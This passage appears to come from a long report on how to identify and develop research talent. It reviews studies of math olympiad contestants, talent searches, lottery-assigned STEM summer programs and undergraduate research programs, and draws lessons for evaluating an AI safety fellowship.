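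About 22% of the olympiad contestants had earned a doctorate in mathematics. After adjusting for country and year, each extra point a contestant scored was associated with a 1-percentage-point higher chance of earning a doctorate and about 2.6% more publications. Gold medalists who earned a mathematics doctorate were fifty times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as graduates of ten leading departments. Fewer than ten contestants won the medal, though, so the true ratio could be very different from fifty.

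Many mathematicians would object that contests test the wrong skills. Every IMO problem has a known solution, and contestants have little time, no books and nobody to talk to. A researcher may spend months on a question that has no answer, and often has to think of the question first. Coaching probably also raises scores, and Agarwal and Gaule don't try to separate practice from innate ability.

Scores still predict research, even though all of this should make them worse at it, and points on the hardest problems predict it best. In Agarwal and Gaule's online appendix, each point on the two hardest problems is associated with a 1.3 percentage point higher chance of a doctorate, compared with 0.9 for each point on the other four. If scores mostly reflected fast work on familiar types of problem, points on the easier problems should predict a doctorate at least as well.

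The objection is stronger when someone has to judge an individual. Score, country and year together explain only about 15% of the variation in who earned a doctorate, and 2% of the variation in who later spoke at the International Congress of Mathematicians, a high honor. The data also can't show how many good researchers never entered a contest or did badly in one. A fellowship could reasonably treat a medal as a reason to look closely at an applicant, but not reject applicants for lacking one.

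### Equal scores, different careers

Contestants from low-income countries were 15 percentage points less likely to earn a mathematics doctorate than contestants from high-income countries with the same score, a large gap given that only 26% of the high-income group earned one. The low-income group also produced about 29% fewer publications and received about 43% fewer citations. Agarwal and Gaule report these gaps as 34% and 56%, which are differences in logarithms. The converted figures are rough because Agarwal and Gaule add one to everybody's count to include people with no publications.

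Two contestants who both score 20 have shown the same problem-solving ability, whatever mix of talent and training got them there. If one later publishes much less, the cause must be something that happened after the exam or that the exam didn't measure. Comparing people with the same score therefore rules out the most obvious explanation for why poorer countries produce fewer mathematicians, which is that their teenagers learn less mathematics.

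The first kind of cause includes worse universities and less money. The second kind is harder to rule out. Students in poorer countries may enter contests to win a university place rather than because they love mathematics. They may have trained harder for the same score, in which case their ability would be lower than the score suggests. Or they may have had less training, since rich countries have better camps and materials, in which case the gap in opportunity would be bigger than it looks. Some may also be doing valuable work outside mathematics. Medalists from low-income countries were not clearly more likely than other medalists to hold academic jobs in other fields or industry jobs that could be found online, but many useful jobs leave no trace there.

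These are also only the people their countries found. High-income countries have about 15% of the world's population but supplied 48% of the contestants and 64% of the gold medalists. Some of this gap comes from the rules, which give a small rich country as many places as a large poor one. Still, many teenagers who could have done well probably never heard of the contest.

Olympiad medals can also be used to test whether recognition alone changes a career. Medals depend only on the score, and the cutoffs vary from year to year, so contestants can't aim for them. Agarwal and Gaule used a regression discontinuity to compare contestants just above and just below the cutoffs for bronze, silver and gold. They estimated that reaching a cutoff raised the chance of a doctorate by 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −3.5 to 6.3. A medal therefore seems to have little signal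 value for a future mathematician, although a modest benefit is possible. Everyone in this comparison had already reached the IMO, so it can't show the effect of getting there. A medal also doesn't provide a teacher or a salary, which may be what a talented student lacks.

### Money and migration

*Why U.S. Immigration Barriers Matter for the Global Advancement of Science* (Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 610 former contestants, most of them recent, about where they had wanted to go to university. Among those from developing countries, 66% had wanted to study in the United States but only 25% did, while 11% had wanted to study in their own country and 51% did.

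Some of them presumably weren't admitted, so the researchers also asked respondents to choose between hypothetical offers, such as Stanford without funding and New York University with it. People from developing countries chose the funded offer 27 percentage points more often than people from rich countries given the same choices. Among respondents from developing countries who hadn't applied to American universities, 57% called tuition or living costs a very important reason. Only 11% to 15% of non-applicants, from rich or developing countries, said the same of the immigration climate. Money therefore looks like a bigger obstacle than visas, at least for undergraduates. The survey reached people through their national olympiad organizers and received only about a tenth as many replies as there are contestants in a decade, so the exact percentages may not hold for those who didn't reply.

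It is less clear whether paying for them to move would produce more mathematics. The researchers compared medalists with the same score, adjusting for home country and year. Those who had moved to the United States had about five times the citation-weighted output of those who stayed home, and about 1.6 times that of those who moved to countries other than the US and UK. The paper's abstract gives "up to six times" for the comparison with other migrants, but the large ratios in its tables are for the comparison with people who stayed home.

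These ratios almost certainly exaggerate the effect of moving. American universities try to recruit the most promising mathematicians, and two people with equal scores at 18 may show very different promise at 22. The researchers could also trace only 55% of the medalists, and they counted everyone else as having stayed home. Active mathematicians are easy to find online, so the group counted as staying home probably includes many people who left research, wherever they now live.

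Agarwal, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Why U.S. immigration matters for the global advancement of science* that removing immigration barriers could raise the scientific output of future cohorts by up to 50%. Their earlier working paper gave an estimate of 42%, which assumed that moving caused the whole gap in output between people who moved and people who stayed. If half of that gap exists because more productive people were more likely to move, the gain would be about half as large.

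### Exposure to inventors

*Who Becomes an Inventor in America?* (2019), by Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues, finds a similar gap within one rich country, and much earlier in life. The researchers linked patent records to tax and school records, covering more than a million inventors. *Finding America's “Lost Einsteins”*, a summary from the researchers' institute, Opportunity Insights, reports that children with parents in the top 1% by income were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from families below the median. Test scores don't explain the gap, since low-income children who scored in the top 5% in third-grade mathematics were no more likely to become inventors than affluent children who scored below average.

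Low-income children then fall further behind, and by eighth grade differences in test scores account for half of the gap in invention. A contest for 17-year-olds would therefore miss many of the children who looked most promising at eight.

Bell and colleagues think that exposure to inventors is part of the reason. Children who grew up around more inventors were more likely to become inventors themselves. That alone proves little, since such places also tend to have good schools and rich parents. But children whose parents held patents in one type of technology were likely to patent in that same type rather than in closely related ones. Girls were more likely to invent in a given field if they grew up near women who had patents in it, while living near male inventors made no difference. Better schools would presumably help in every field, so they wouldn't produce such specific patterns. Parents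 might still pass on a particular interest or a useful contact, so the result for neighbors is more persuasive than the result for parents.

Opportunity Insights calculates that the American innovation rate would quadruple if women, minorities and children from low-income families invented at the same rate as high-income white men. This calculation measures the size of the gap but doesn't estimate how much of it any program could close.

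If exposure matters this much, a fellowship might do its most useful work before anyone applies. A mathematician who has never met anyone working on AI safety may not think of it as something she could do, however good the fellowship is.

### Talent searches at age 12

Julian Stanley founded the Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth at Johns Hopkins University in 1971 to find and help mathematically gifted children. *Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth After 35 Years* (Lubinski and Benbow, 2006) describes five cohorts with more than 5,000 members. Researchers chose the members of four cohorts mainly when they were 12 or 13. Almost all candidates first had to score in the top 3% on an ordinary school test. Most then took the SAT, a university admissions test meant for students four or five years older. Nearly all such children score close to the maximum on ordinary tests, so those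 tests can't tell them apart.

The SAT could distinguish among high-scoring children. By their mid-30s, 30% of those who had scored at least 500 out of 800 in mathematics or verbal reasoning had a doctorate, counting degrees in law and medicine. Among those who had scored at least 700, which about one child in 10,000 can do, 50% had one, compared with about 1% of the whole US population. The 700 group had also won academic posts at leading universities about as often as a fifth cohort, whom the researchers had recruited from top American graduate programs in science, engineering and mathematics.

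Lubinski, Benbow and Harrison Kell later followed up two cohorts, and one participant quotes their results in a blog post, *Life Paths and Accomplishments of Mathematically Precocious Males and Females* (2015). About four decades after the search, 4.1% of participants had tenure at a major research university and 2.3% were top executives at well-known companies. The two cohorts together had 681 patents. The next survey of the 1970s cohorts will start in January 2027, according to *Study Updates* (Benbow and Lubinski, 2026).

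This is an impressive record of prediction, but it doesn't show that the study helped anybody. A summer camp that admitted only children with scores of 700 and had them play cards for three weeks could truthfully report that half its alumni earned doctorates, fifty times the national rate.

The study did provide services as well as tests, and its directors think that the right teaching makes a difference. In *Intellectual Precocity*, Lubinski and Benbow (2021) cite two 25-year studies of acceleration, or moving able children through school material faster. Children who had more of it later published more research and produced more other creative work than equally able children who had less. This comparison is better than one with the general public, but Lubinski and Benbow also show that interests and willingness to work long hours predict achievement. A child who loves mathematics and likes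 hard work is more likely to ask for harder classes, and also more likely to publish later without them. Acceleration at least seems safe, since a 35-year follow-up of 1,636 participants found no sign that it harmed their well-being.

### Changing who gets found

Even a good test finds only people with the abilities it measures. In the 1920s the psychologist Lewis Terman selected gifted children for a study with an IQ test that relied heavily on verbal ability. Lubinski and Benbow note that he tested and rejected two future Nobel laureates in physics, Luis Alvarez and William Shockley. They believe a mathematics test would have identified both. Talent searches still rarely test spatial reasoning, the ability to picture and rotate shapes, and so miss about half of the children in the top 1% for it. Lubinski and Benbow call these children the largest pool of untapped intellectual talent they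 know of. A fellowship that screens everyone with a timed coding test might similarly reject good theorists.

Other people go unnoticed because nobody tests them. In *Universal Screening Increases the Representation of Low-Income and Minority Students in Gifted Education* (2016), David Card and Laura Giuliano studied a large Florida school district that had relied mainly on parents and teachers to suggest children for its gifted program. When the district began screening every second-grader, the shares of poor, Black and Hispanic children entering the program rose substantially. The district had not lowered its standard for admission, so the old system had been overlooking children who qualified.

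That result does not show whether the programs help, because a child can qualify for one and gain nothing from it. Admission lotteries provide better evidence, including one for a summer program that changed where able students applied to college.

Safety fellowships mostly consider people who have heard of them and think they might get in, which is much like relying on teacher referrals. They could try the Florida approach by inviting, say, every mathematics doctoral student at 40 universities to take the usual admissions test, and holding them to the usual standard. If they chose the 40 at random from a list of 80, they could also compare how many students from the invited and uninvited universities were working on AI safety a few years later. That comparison would measure the combined effect of the invitation and the fellowship, including the effect on people who would not otherwise have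 applied.

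## Science summer programs that admitted students by lottery

Stanley's talent search identified able children and followed them for decades, but it couldn't show whether a summer course changes what they do next. An elite technical university in the northeastern United States runs free summer programs in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) for students about to start their last year of high school, most of them from groups underrepresented in those fields. From 2014 to 2016 it allocated most of the places by lottery, which made it possible to measure how the programs affected what students did next.

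*STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2022) tracks 2,084 applicants through college. It doesn't name the university. Cohodes, Ho and Robles revised the paper in September 2024, when they had six years of college records for all three cohorts. A journal published it online in April 2026 as *Diversifying the STEM Pipeline* (Cohodes, Ho and Robles, 2026).

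The university offered three programs. Students in the six-week program lived on campus and took mathematics, physics, life sciences, humanities and an elective such as genomics. They also toured laboratories, visited companies and met admissions officers. The one-week program, also on campus, combined an engineering project with a shorter version of the six-week program. The online program lasted six months and included videos, engineering assignments, small groups led by the university's students, and five days on campus.

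All three programs gave students some help with applying to college. The six-week program offered personal counseling, the one-week program held information sessions and the online program had a forum for questions, according to the Ford School of Public Policy's *From STEM to earn* (2026). The six-week program cost about $15,000 per student, and the other two cost about $2,000 each.

### How the lottery worked

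More than 2,000 students applied each year. Admissions staff narrowed them down to about 700 finalists, and small committees rated them on their academic preparation and personal circumstances. A single lottery among all the finalists would have given the clearest results, but staff worried that the best candidates might get nothing while weaker ones got the most intensive program. The researchers agreed to a compromise. In 2015 and 2016, the highest-ranked finalists were guaranteed a place, and a draw decided which of the three programs each would attend. The rest entered a draw between the online program and no program. The 2014 cohort had three groups instead of two.

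| Draw | Six-week | One-week | Online | No program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014, highest ranked | 61 | 62 | – | – |
| 2014, next | – | 60 | 70 | – |
| 2014, the rest | – | – | 102 | 279 |
| 2015, highest ranked | 80 | 110 | 74 | – |
| 2015, the rest | – | – | 76 | 361 |
| 2016, highest ranked | 90 | 76 | 74 | – |
| 2016, the rest | – | – | 76 | 433 |

No lottery offered some students the six-week program and others nothing, so the trial can compare those two outcomes only indirectly. Among the highest-ranked students in 2015 and 2016, those offered the six-week program were 8.8 percentage points more likely to earn a STEM degree within six years than those offered the online program. Among the lower-ranked students, those offered the online program were 3.0 points more likely to earn one than those offered nothing. Adding the two differences gives an estimate of 11.8 points for the six-week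 program compared with no program.

Write Y(6), Y(online) and Y(0) for a student's outcome with an offer of the six-week program, the online program or nothing. For the highest-ranked students:

E[Y(6) − Y(0)] = E[Y(6) − Y(online)] + E[Y(online) − Y(0)]

The researchers use the top draw to estimate the first term on the right. They can't use it to estimate the second, because everyone in that draw got an offer, so they use the online program's effect on lower-ranked students instead. This works only if the online program would have helped students in the top draw as much as it helped lower-ranked students.

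This assumption matters more for elite-college degrees than for STEM degrees. If the online program did nothing for the strongest students, the six-week program's effect on STEM degrees would fall from 11.8 points to 8.8, and its effect on degrees from elite colleges would fall from 13.0 points to 3.6. Cohodes and colleagues checked whether higher-rated students responded differently within each draw. Where the online program's effects differed, higher-rated students gained more, at least in elite degrees. If that pattern continues into the top group, the 13-point estimate is too low, but the subgroups are small.

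### Results after six years

The paper's main estimates combine all three cohorts in a single model, which relies on a similar assumption and gives similar results. The table shows how much each offer changed the share of students earning a degree within six years of high school. Elite colleges are those that Barron's, a college guide, rates "most competitive". The 95% intervals, in brackets, come from the published standard errors.

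| Offer | Any four-year degree | Degree from an elite college | STEM degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 77% | 43% | 52% |
| Six-week | +2.5 points (−5 to 10) | +11.5 points (−0.5 to 23) | +11.5 points (−1 to 24) |
| One-week | +8.8 points (1 to 16) | +14.8 points (4 to 25) | +11.5 points (1 to 22) |
| Online | +4.0 points (0.3 to 8) | +9.4 points (2 to 17) | +2.8 points (−2 to 7) |

Of the students offered no program, 52% earned a STEM degree, compared with an estimated 64% of those offered either campus program and 55% of those offered the online one. Between 77% and 87% of students took up their offers, and many in the control group attended other summer programs. The gain from attending a program rather than none was therefore probably larger than these differences, as in the coding trial in Argentina and Colombia.

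The result for the six-week program is weaker than the paper's summary suggests, because its effect on STEM degrees is significant only at the 10% level. This program was the most expensive and also had the smallest effect on overall graduation, though that may be chance. It mostly moved students who would have graduated anyway into STEM subjects, especially engineering. A little of this shift may come from record-keeping, because the six-week program sent many more students to the host university, which always reports a graduate's major. National records lack a major for 12% to 15% of graduates. Counting the missing majors differently changes the size of some effects but not the overall pattern.

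The programs didn't make students more interested in science. Just after the summer, 93% of students in both the program groups and the control group planned to major in a STEM subject. The programs seem to have helped more of them go on to major in one. People who apply to a safety fellowship also tend to be interested in the field already, so a survey showing that fellows still want to work in it afterwards would be little evidence of the program's effect.

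The college records cover almost everyone in the trial, whether or not they won a place, but the surveys were much less complete. In the first survey after the summer, 85% to 90% of students with an offer replied, but only 65% of the control group did. A safety fellowship could avoid some of this missing data by looking up publications and job titles for everyone who entered the lottery, as the accelerator studies did with funding announcements.

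### What changed between versions

When Cohodes and colleagues released the original version in July 2022, only the first cohort had been out of high school for six years, so they emphasized graduation within four years. They also reported gains in STEM degrees earned within five years for the first two cohorts, of 20 points for the six-week program and 15 for the one-week program. With a third cohort and another year of follow-up, the gain is 11.5 points for each program. J-PAL's *The Effects of STEM Summer Programs on College Major, Persistence, and Graduation*, a summary from a research network that promotes randomized trials, still uses the older numbers.

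The estimated gain in predicted earnings, by contrast, rose from 2–6% in the 2022 version to 3–15% in the revision, which used a different method. The first version assigned students typical earnings for their major, while the revision used median earnings for their major at their particular college. Neither version measured students' actual earnings. The newer estimate probably also counts some of the elite colleges' selection effect as a benefit of the summer programs.

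### Better applications, better colleges

About 88% of the control group went straight to a four-year college, and the programs barely changed that rate. They did change which colleges students attended, raising enrollment at elite colleges by 9 to 17 percentage points. For the six-week program, the whole increase came from the host university, where enrollment rose from 6% to about 22%. The other two programs also raised enrollment at other elite colleges.

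Most of this seems to have started with where students applied. In the control group, 32% applied to the host university, although all of them had wanted to spend a summer there. An offer from any of the programs more than doubled that share, and an offer from the six-week program raised it to 78%. In the surveys, students with offers were also more likely to have applied to other elite colleges and less likely to have applied to just one college. The total number of applications hardly changed, so they seem mainly to have applied to more selective colleges.

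To see whether better colleges could explain the higher graduation rates, Cohodes and colleagues assigned each student the average graduation rate of the first college she attended, then compared the groups. This predicted a gain of about 4 percentage points for the online program, which matched the actual gain. The actual gain was larger than predicted for the one-week program and only about half the predicted size for the six-week program. The method assumes that students who get into a better college because of the program will graduate at the same rate as that college's other students, which may be too optimistic.

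All three programs raised the share of students who earned STEM degrees by more than the mix of subjects at the students' colleges would predict. Something besides better colleges probably helped, such as improved study skills or meeting scientists from similar backgrounds. Teachers College, where Cohodes worked when the first version of the paper came out, noted that the data couldn't separate the effects of the curriculum, role models and friendships with similar students.

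There is little evidence that students learned much more science. In the autumn after the program, 22% of the control group answered a calculus question correctly. Being offered a place raised that share by 3 to 4 percentage points, which isn't statistically significant. But one question is a poor test of six weeks of teaching, and the uneven response to the survey makes the comparison less reliable. Students offered a place reported better study skills, by 0.27 to 0.44 standard deviations, but no more confidence.

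If a safety fellowship works in the same way, its main benefit may be that fellows apply for jobs they would not otherwise have considered. A few good conversations about where to apply might then achieve much of what a three-month program does. Displacement would matter for a fellowship too. Elite colleges have a limited number of places, so students from the summer programs displace other applicants, but this is partly intended because the programs are meant to change who attends.

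### Did the host university favour its own students?

Attending the university's own summer program could also have helped students get in. According to the revised paper, the university admitted about 47% of applicants from the six-week group, 38% from the one-week group, 22% from the online group and 19% from the control group. Part of this gap is probably because students in the campus programs ranked higher to begin with. After adjusting for ranking and other differences, the researchers estimate an advantage of 14 percentage points for the six-week program and 5 for each of the others. When they limit the comparison to control students who had attended another STEM summer program, the six-week program's advantage is about 10 points and the other two programs' advantages disappear.

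Those 10 points could be signal value, since the admissions office that helps choose the summer students also chooses the university's freshmen. They could also reflect better essays or real learning. Cohodes and colleagues treat the estimate as an upper limit on signaling, but the signaling effect could be larger. The comparison covers only students who applied, and the programs changed who applied. If they persuaded weaker students to apply, those students would have lowered the program groups' admission rates and hidden part of the advantage.

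The 2022 version gave signaling a smaller role because it put the control group's admission rate at 34%. The revised rate of 19% may be too low, because it implies that only about 6% of the whole control group got into the university. About 6% enrolled there, so nearly everyone who got in would have had to enroll.

Signaling is less likely to explain why students went to other elite colleges. Those colleges admitted students from these programs at about the same rate as control students who had done another STEM summer program. A fellowship could do a similar check by counting alumni hired by their own mentors, who know them well, separately from alumni hired by organizations with no connection to the program.

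### In person or online

Cohodes, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Residential versus Online?*, avoid the assumption about the two ranking groups by comparing only students in the same draw. They combine the six-week and one-week programs and compare them with the online program, using the 504 highest-ranked students from 2015 and 2016. Students offered a campus program were 8.9 percentage points more likely to earn a STEM degree within six years (95% interval about −1 to 19). The difference for elite degrees was 4.2 points and could easily be due to chance.

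According to the paper, only the fully residential programs greatly increased the number of STEM degrees. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The online program included almost as many days on campus as the one-week program, plus months of other activities, so it's hard to see why two more days in person would matter so much. Still, the result suggests that a mostly online program with a short visit can change where students go to college.

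The one-week program, which the host university no longer runs, looks like the best value. The university spent about $15,000 per extra STEM degree from the one-week program and about $110,000 per extra STEM degree from the six-week program, counting only students who took up their offers. Both figures are very uncertain, and the shorter programs used staff and facilities already paid for through the six-week program. The six-week program was also much better at producing graduates of the host university, which may matter more to the university.

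### An earlier study without a lottery

Robles (2018) had already studied the six-week program using earlier applicants. She compared participants with others who had reached the second-to-last stage of admissions, adjusting for recorded traits. She found that the program tripled enrollment at the host university but had no detectable effect on graduation rates. The trial paper instead describes her study as finding increases in both graduation and STEM degrees.

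The trial's results largely match those in her summary. Enrollment at the university nearly quadrupled, and the 2.5-point gain in graduation is too small to distinguish from zero. This is encouraging for programs that have records of their finalists but never ran a lottery. But it is only one case, and the trial's estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate bias in hers.

The adjustments probably mattered, because omitting the one for ranking group made most of the estimated effects too large in the 2022 version of the trial paper. Higher-ranked students did better in college whether or not they attended a program, so the committees' ratings were informative, unlike the judges' scores in Nigeria.

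### Running a lottery without losing the best applicants

The university's compromise would suit a fellowship whose staff want to be sure of getting their favourite applicants. The highest-ranked students always got something, and staff could also exempt students from the draw. They exempted 28 over three years, mostly to make sure certain areas were represented. The researchers left these students out of the analysis, so the exemptions didn't bias the comparison.

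The lottery didn't reduce the number of places either. The university had to reject hundreds of finalists each year anyway, and these became the control group. Following them took little work because their outcomes were already in college records, so the researchers could include all 1,073 and get more precise estimates than with a control group only as large as the admitted group.

Suppose the invented fellowship with 100 places admits its 60 favourite applicants outright and fills the other 40 places by lottery from the next 120. If 80% of the lottery's winners and 70% of its losers later work in the field, the margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 16 points with one cohort and about 7 with five cohorts combined. The difference would estimate the fellowship's effect only on applicants near the admission line.

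The program could hold a separate draw for the 60 favourites, for example to assign them to a three-month or six-month version. That would show whether the extra three months help strong applicants, but not whether those applicants needed the fellowship at all. To learn that, the program would have to put a few of them in the admissions lottery.

The program should also settle the rules of the draw in advance. In 2015 and 2016, the university's research office ran many lotteries and showed staff about 50 that met their regional preferences and produced similar groups. The researchers recommended one and staff accepted it. Cohodes and colleagues later checked their results against 1,000 simulated draws under the same constraints, and their conclusions held. But staff who see 50 lists of names could pick the one that includes their favourites. Having a computer choose among the acceptable draws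 would be safer.

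## Undergraduate research experiences

Since 1987, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) has funded undergraduates to do research through its Research Experiences for Undergraduates (REU) program. REU Sites bring a group of students to one institution to work on related projects, and REU Supplements add students to a research grant.

A typical site takes eight to ten students for about ten weeks each summer, many of them from colleges that offer little research. Each student gets a stipend, a faculty mentor and an independent project. Zhang (2025) reports in *Funding Cuts Hit STEM Career Pipelines* that a three-year site grant at Portland State University was worth $500,000, which comes to between $17,000 and $21,000 per student. Apart from the participants' age, these programs are very similar to summer safety fellowships.

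### Participants and rejected applicants

A 2018 study in *BioScience* by Alan Wilson of Auburn University and his colleagues followed 88 students who took part in REUs at five field-biology and field-ecology sites in the summers of 2009 to 2011. It compared them with 88 demographically similar applicants whom the sites had rejected. Participants were 48% more likely to pursue a doctorate in a STEM field, according to the University of Washington, where some of the mentors worked.

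The university's account gives only this relative difference, without the underlying proportions needed to judge its importance. A rise from 25% to 37% would mean one more doctoral student for every eight participants, while a rise from 50% to 74% would mean one more for every four. With 88 people in each group, the smaller rise could easily be due to chance, but the larger one would be hard to explain by chance.

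Rejected applicants are a better comparison group than students who never applied, because they also wanted to spend a summer doing research. But Wilson and his colleagues matched the pairs mainly on demographics, while the people choosing students normally see transcripts, essays and letters from professors, which also help decide who gets into graduate school.

Suppose 60% of applicants with strong recommendation letters would start a doctorate with or without the summer program, as would 20% of the other applicants. If three-quarters of the accepted students have strong letters but only 35% of the rejected students do, then 50% of the accepted students and 34% of the rejected students will start doctorates. The accepted students would be 47% more likely to do so even if the summer had no effect. The rejected students also may not have come close to being accepted.

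Adam Summers, a co-author who had mentored students in the program, said the open question was whether such programs "actually boost people up or just stir the pot". He thought the paper provided "really nice evidence" that they boost people up. The paper makes it more plausible that the program helped students, but good selection could also explain the results.

### Plans and enrollment

Finding out who finishes a doctorate can take more than ten years, so many researchers ask students about their plans instead. *Making a Difference in Science Education* (Eagan, Hurtado and colleagues, 2013) used a national sample of 4,152 students at 219 colleges who had entered in 2004 intending to study a STEM subject and answered a second survey in 2008. The researchers weighted students by their estimated chance of joining a research program, much as Hallen and colleagues did with startups. After weighting,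 participants were 14.5 percentage points more likely than non-participants to plan on a STEM graduate or professional program.

The gap fell to 9 points in a model that also adjusted for experiences during college, such as grades and support from faculty. That isn't necessarily a better estimate. If a student has a supportive professor because she joined a research program, adjusting for the professor's support removes part of the program's effect from the estimate.

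A bigger problem is that the 2008 survey asked about research and plans at the same time. A student who decided on graduate school in her second year, then did research to improve her application, looks the same in the data as one who applied because of her research. Eagan and colleagues controlled for the degrees students hoped for as freshmen, but not for decisions they made between then and joining a program. They also counted the health professions as STEM, so some of these students were probably heading for medical school rather than research.

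Many people don't carry out their plans. Eagan and colleagues cite a national survey in which about half of the graduates who planned on further study had enrolled within ten years, compared with 17% of those who had no such plans. If plans that come from a research program turn into enrollment at the same rate, a 14.5-point increase in the share of students who plan on further study would raise enrollment by only about 5 points. A safety fellowship that asks people in the final week whether they intend to stay in the field should expect a similar drop between the effect on intentions and the effect on careers.

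*Reversing Underrepresentation* (Hurtado, Eagan and colleagues, 2014) measured actual enrollment, using survey answers from 7,331 people with STEM bachelor's degrees seven years after they had entered college. About 35% had started a STEM graduate or professional program. After weighting, the share was about 9 percentage points higher among people who had joined a structured research program, and 14 points higher among those who had done research with a faculty member.

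The nine-point gap is larger than plans alone would predict. Research may help people get into graduate school as well as make them want to go, for instance by giving a professor something to write about in a recommendation letter. But weighting had already cut the gaps by 6 to 8 points, and some selection bias probably remained. Professors choose whom to work with, which may be why research with faculty looks more effective than a structured program. Only 24% of reachable people answered the later survey, so the estimates could also be off if students who did research and went on to succeed were especially likely to reply.

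### Staying long enough to do research

Since 2006, the Freshman Research Initiative at the University of Texas at Austin has put students into faculty-led research from their first year, as part of their courses, for up to three semesters. UT Austin's *For 20 Years a UT Initiative Has Put First-Year Students* (2026) calls it a national model. UT Austin's *Undergraduate Experiences in Freshman Research Initiative Deliver Lasting Benefits* reports that it costs about $1,000 more per student than an ordinary laboratory course.

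The Texas Scientist's *Doing Real Science* describes a study that compared 2,499 participants in UT Austin's undergraduate research program with a matched group. *Hands-On Science Courses Boost Graduation Rates and STEM Retention* (UT Austin, 2016) credits the program with raising the share of students who graduate within six years from 66% to 83%, and the share of those graduates with a STEM degree from 71% to 94%. Multiplied together, these rates imply that about 78% of participants earned a STEM degree within six years, compared with about 47% of similar students.

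That 31-point gain is nearly three times the effect of the six-week lottery program for high-school students, which cost $15,000 per student. The students and programs were different, but an effect this large needs good evidence. In the study that found the 31-point gain, students chose whether to join. The National Academies list the 13 traits that the researchers used for matching. The list includes test scores, family income and high-school science credits, but nothing about how much a student wanted to be a scientist.

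Timing could exaggerate the result further. The National Academies describe the result as applying to students who took all three semesters, which excludes anyone who dropped out in their first year. Suppose 100 students start a course that has no effect on graduation, 20 leave college before completing it, and 66 eventually graduate. The graduation rate is 66% for the whole group but 83% for the 80 who completed the course. This exclusion could account for the whole reported gain in graduation unless the matched students had also stayed for three semesters.

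Other research on early exposure is less encouraging. The Council of Independent Colleges' *Early Exposure to Undergraduate Research Positively Impacts Later Academic Performance* (2023) summarizes findings that early research was associated with better grades and more satisfaction, but had no apparent effect on retention, graduation or students' desire for a graduate degree.

Barker, Messier and colleagues (2023) followed students further in *Undergraduate Research Experience and Post-graduate Achievement Among Students from Underrepresented Groups*. Their sample was 10,143 students across the 23 campuses of California State University. All belonged to the Louis Stokes Alliance for Minority Participation (LSAMP), an NSF program that offers advising, academic support and research to students from groups underrepresented in science. About a third had done research with a faculty mentor. Because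 the rest were also LSAMP members, they too had access to the program's advising and academic support. The table gives the results after matching.

| Outcome | First-year entrants, no research | First-year entrants, research | Transfer students, no research | Transfer students, research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM bachelor's degree | 54% | 86% | 72% | 90% |
| Any enrollment after a bachelor's degree | 35% | 54% | 42% | 57% |
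| STEM master's degree or doctorate | 6% | 15% | 9% | 17% |

These outcomes come from college and national records, so they are more reliable than stated plans. But most undergraduate researchers are in their third or fourth year, so many students who left science early never had the chance to do research. This probably explains part of the 32-point gap in bachelor's degrees among first-year entrants, and some of that gap carries over to graduate degrees. If students without research experience had finished STEM bachelor's degrees as often as those with it, and then gone on to graduate degrees at their group's actual rate, about 10% would have earned a graduate degree instead of 6%, removing about 4 points of the 9-point gap.

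The remaining 5 points may not all be due to research. Barker and colleagues matched students on traits such as major, family income, test scores and earlier grades, but not on ambition or how well they did after they arrived. They could also find only 68% of LSAMP participants in the national records.

The 19-point gap in later enrollment covers any subject at any level, because the records didn't reliably show subject or level until someone earned a degree. The 9-point gap covers only completed STEM degrees. Some students were studying other subjects and recent graduates had not had time to finish, so the smaller gap doesn't mean that half of the extra students dropped out.

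### Doctorates after 20 years

*Broadening participation* (Woodcock, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring whether students became scientists. It followed 743 students from 2005 to 2025, about half of whom had joined one of two programs run by the National Institutes of Health. The programs, Research Initiative for Scientific Enhancement (RISE) and Minority Access to Research Careers (MARC), combine research with mentoring, financial support and preparation for graduate school. Among RISE students, 20% earned a PhD, compared with 10% of a matched comparison group. For MARC, the more selective program, the figures were 34% and 15%.

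This study accounts for ambition better than the others because the researchers matched students on how strongly they intended to become research scientists, as well as on grades and nine other traits. They also drew some comparison students from universities with neither program, so those students could not have been rejected by one.

The matching was still imperfect. MARC students had average grades of 3.57 and rated their intention to do research at 9.3 out of 10, compared with 3.39 and 8.6 in their matched group. Woodcock and colleagues treat these differences as statistically insignificant, but each is about half a standard deviation. Adjusting for both reduced the programs' combined odds ratio from 2.34 to 2.06. About 11% of the control group earned a PhD, so the adjusted odds ratio implies that the programs raised this to roughly 20%. Woodcock and colleagues convert the odds ratio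 into a 67% likelihood of completing a PhD, which can't be right because only 22% of participants completed one.

Woodcock and colleagues also dropped 131 comparison students who had funding from other sources. This gives a cleaner comparison with no such support, but other funders had chosen those students, so they may have been the most likely to succeed. A RISE program typically received about $20,000 per student each year in 2005. If its 10-point gain is real, each extra doctorate cost about $200,000 for every year students spent in the program.

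### Random assignment at Michigan

When the National Academies reviewed undergraduate research in 2017, they found very few studies that could show cause and effect. One was a 1998 study from the University of Michigan, which had chosen some applicants to a research program at random. Participants were less likely to leave their major than applicants who were not selected. The effect was clearest for African American students and was not statistically significant for white or Hispanic students taken separately.

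A 2002 follow-up examined whether students went on to graduate school. The National Academies describe it as a randomized comparison in which 82% of research students went on to graduate study, compared with 65% of the others. Eagan and colleagues describe the same figures as a comparison of three groups of alumni. About 82% of the program's alumni and 82% of those who had found research elsewhere on campus went on to graduate study, compared with 65% of those who had done no research.

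If that description is right, the 17-point gap compares students who did research with students who did not, rather than accepted applicants with rejected ones. A rejected applicant who was determined enough to find research elsewhere counts as a researcher, which leaves the less determined ones in the other group. A fair comparison would keep all the rejected applicants together, whatever they did next. If half of them had found research elsewhere, about 74% of all rejected applicants would have gone to graduate school, and the effect of getting a place would be 8 points.

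There seem to be no lottery or cutoff studies since the 2017 review of how undergraduate research affects later careers. Both Barker and colleagues and Woodcock and colleagues used matching, as did *Faculty curriculum development to open the gates to STEM*, a 2026 study of introductory courses that include research. Barker and colleagues considered a randomized experiment infeasible because students choose whether to do research. But a program with more applicants than places could still allocate some places by lottery, as the high-school programs did.

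### When a summer puts someone off research

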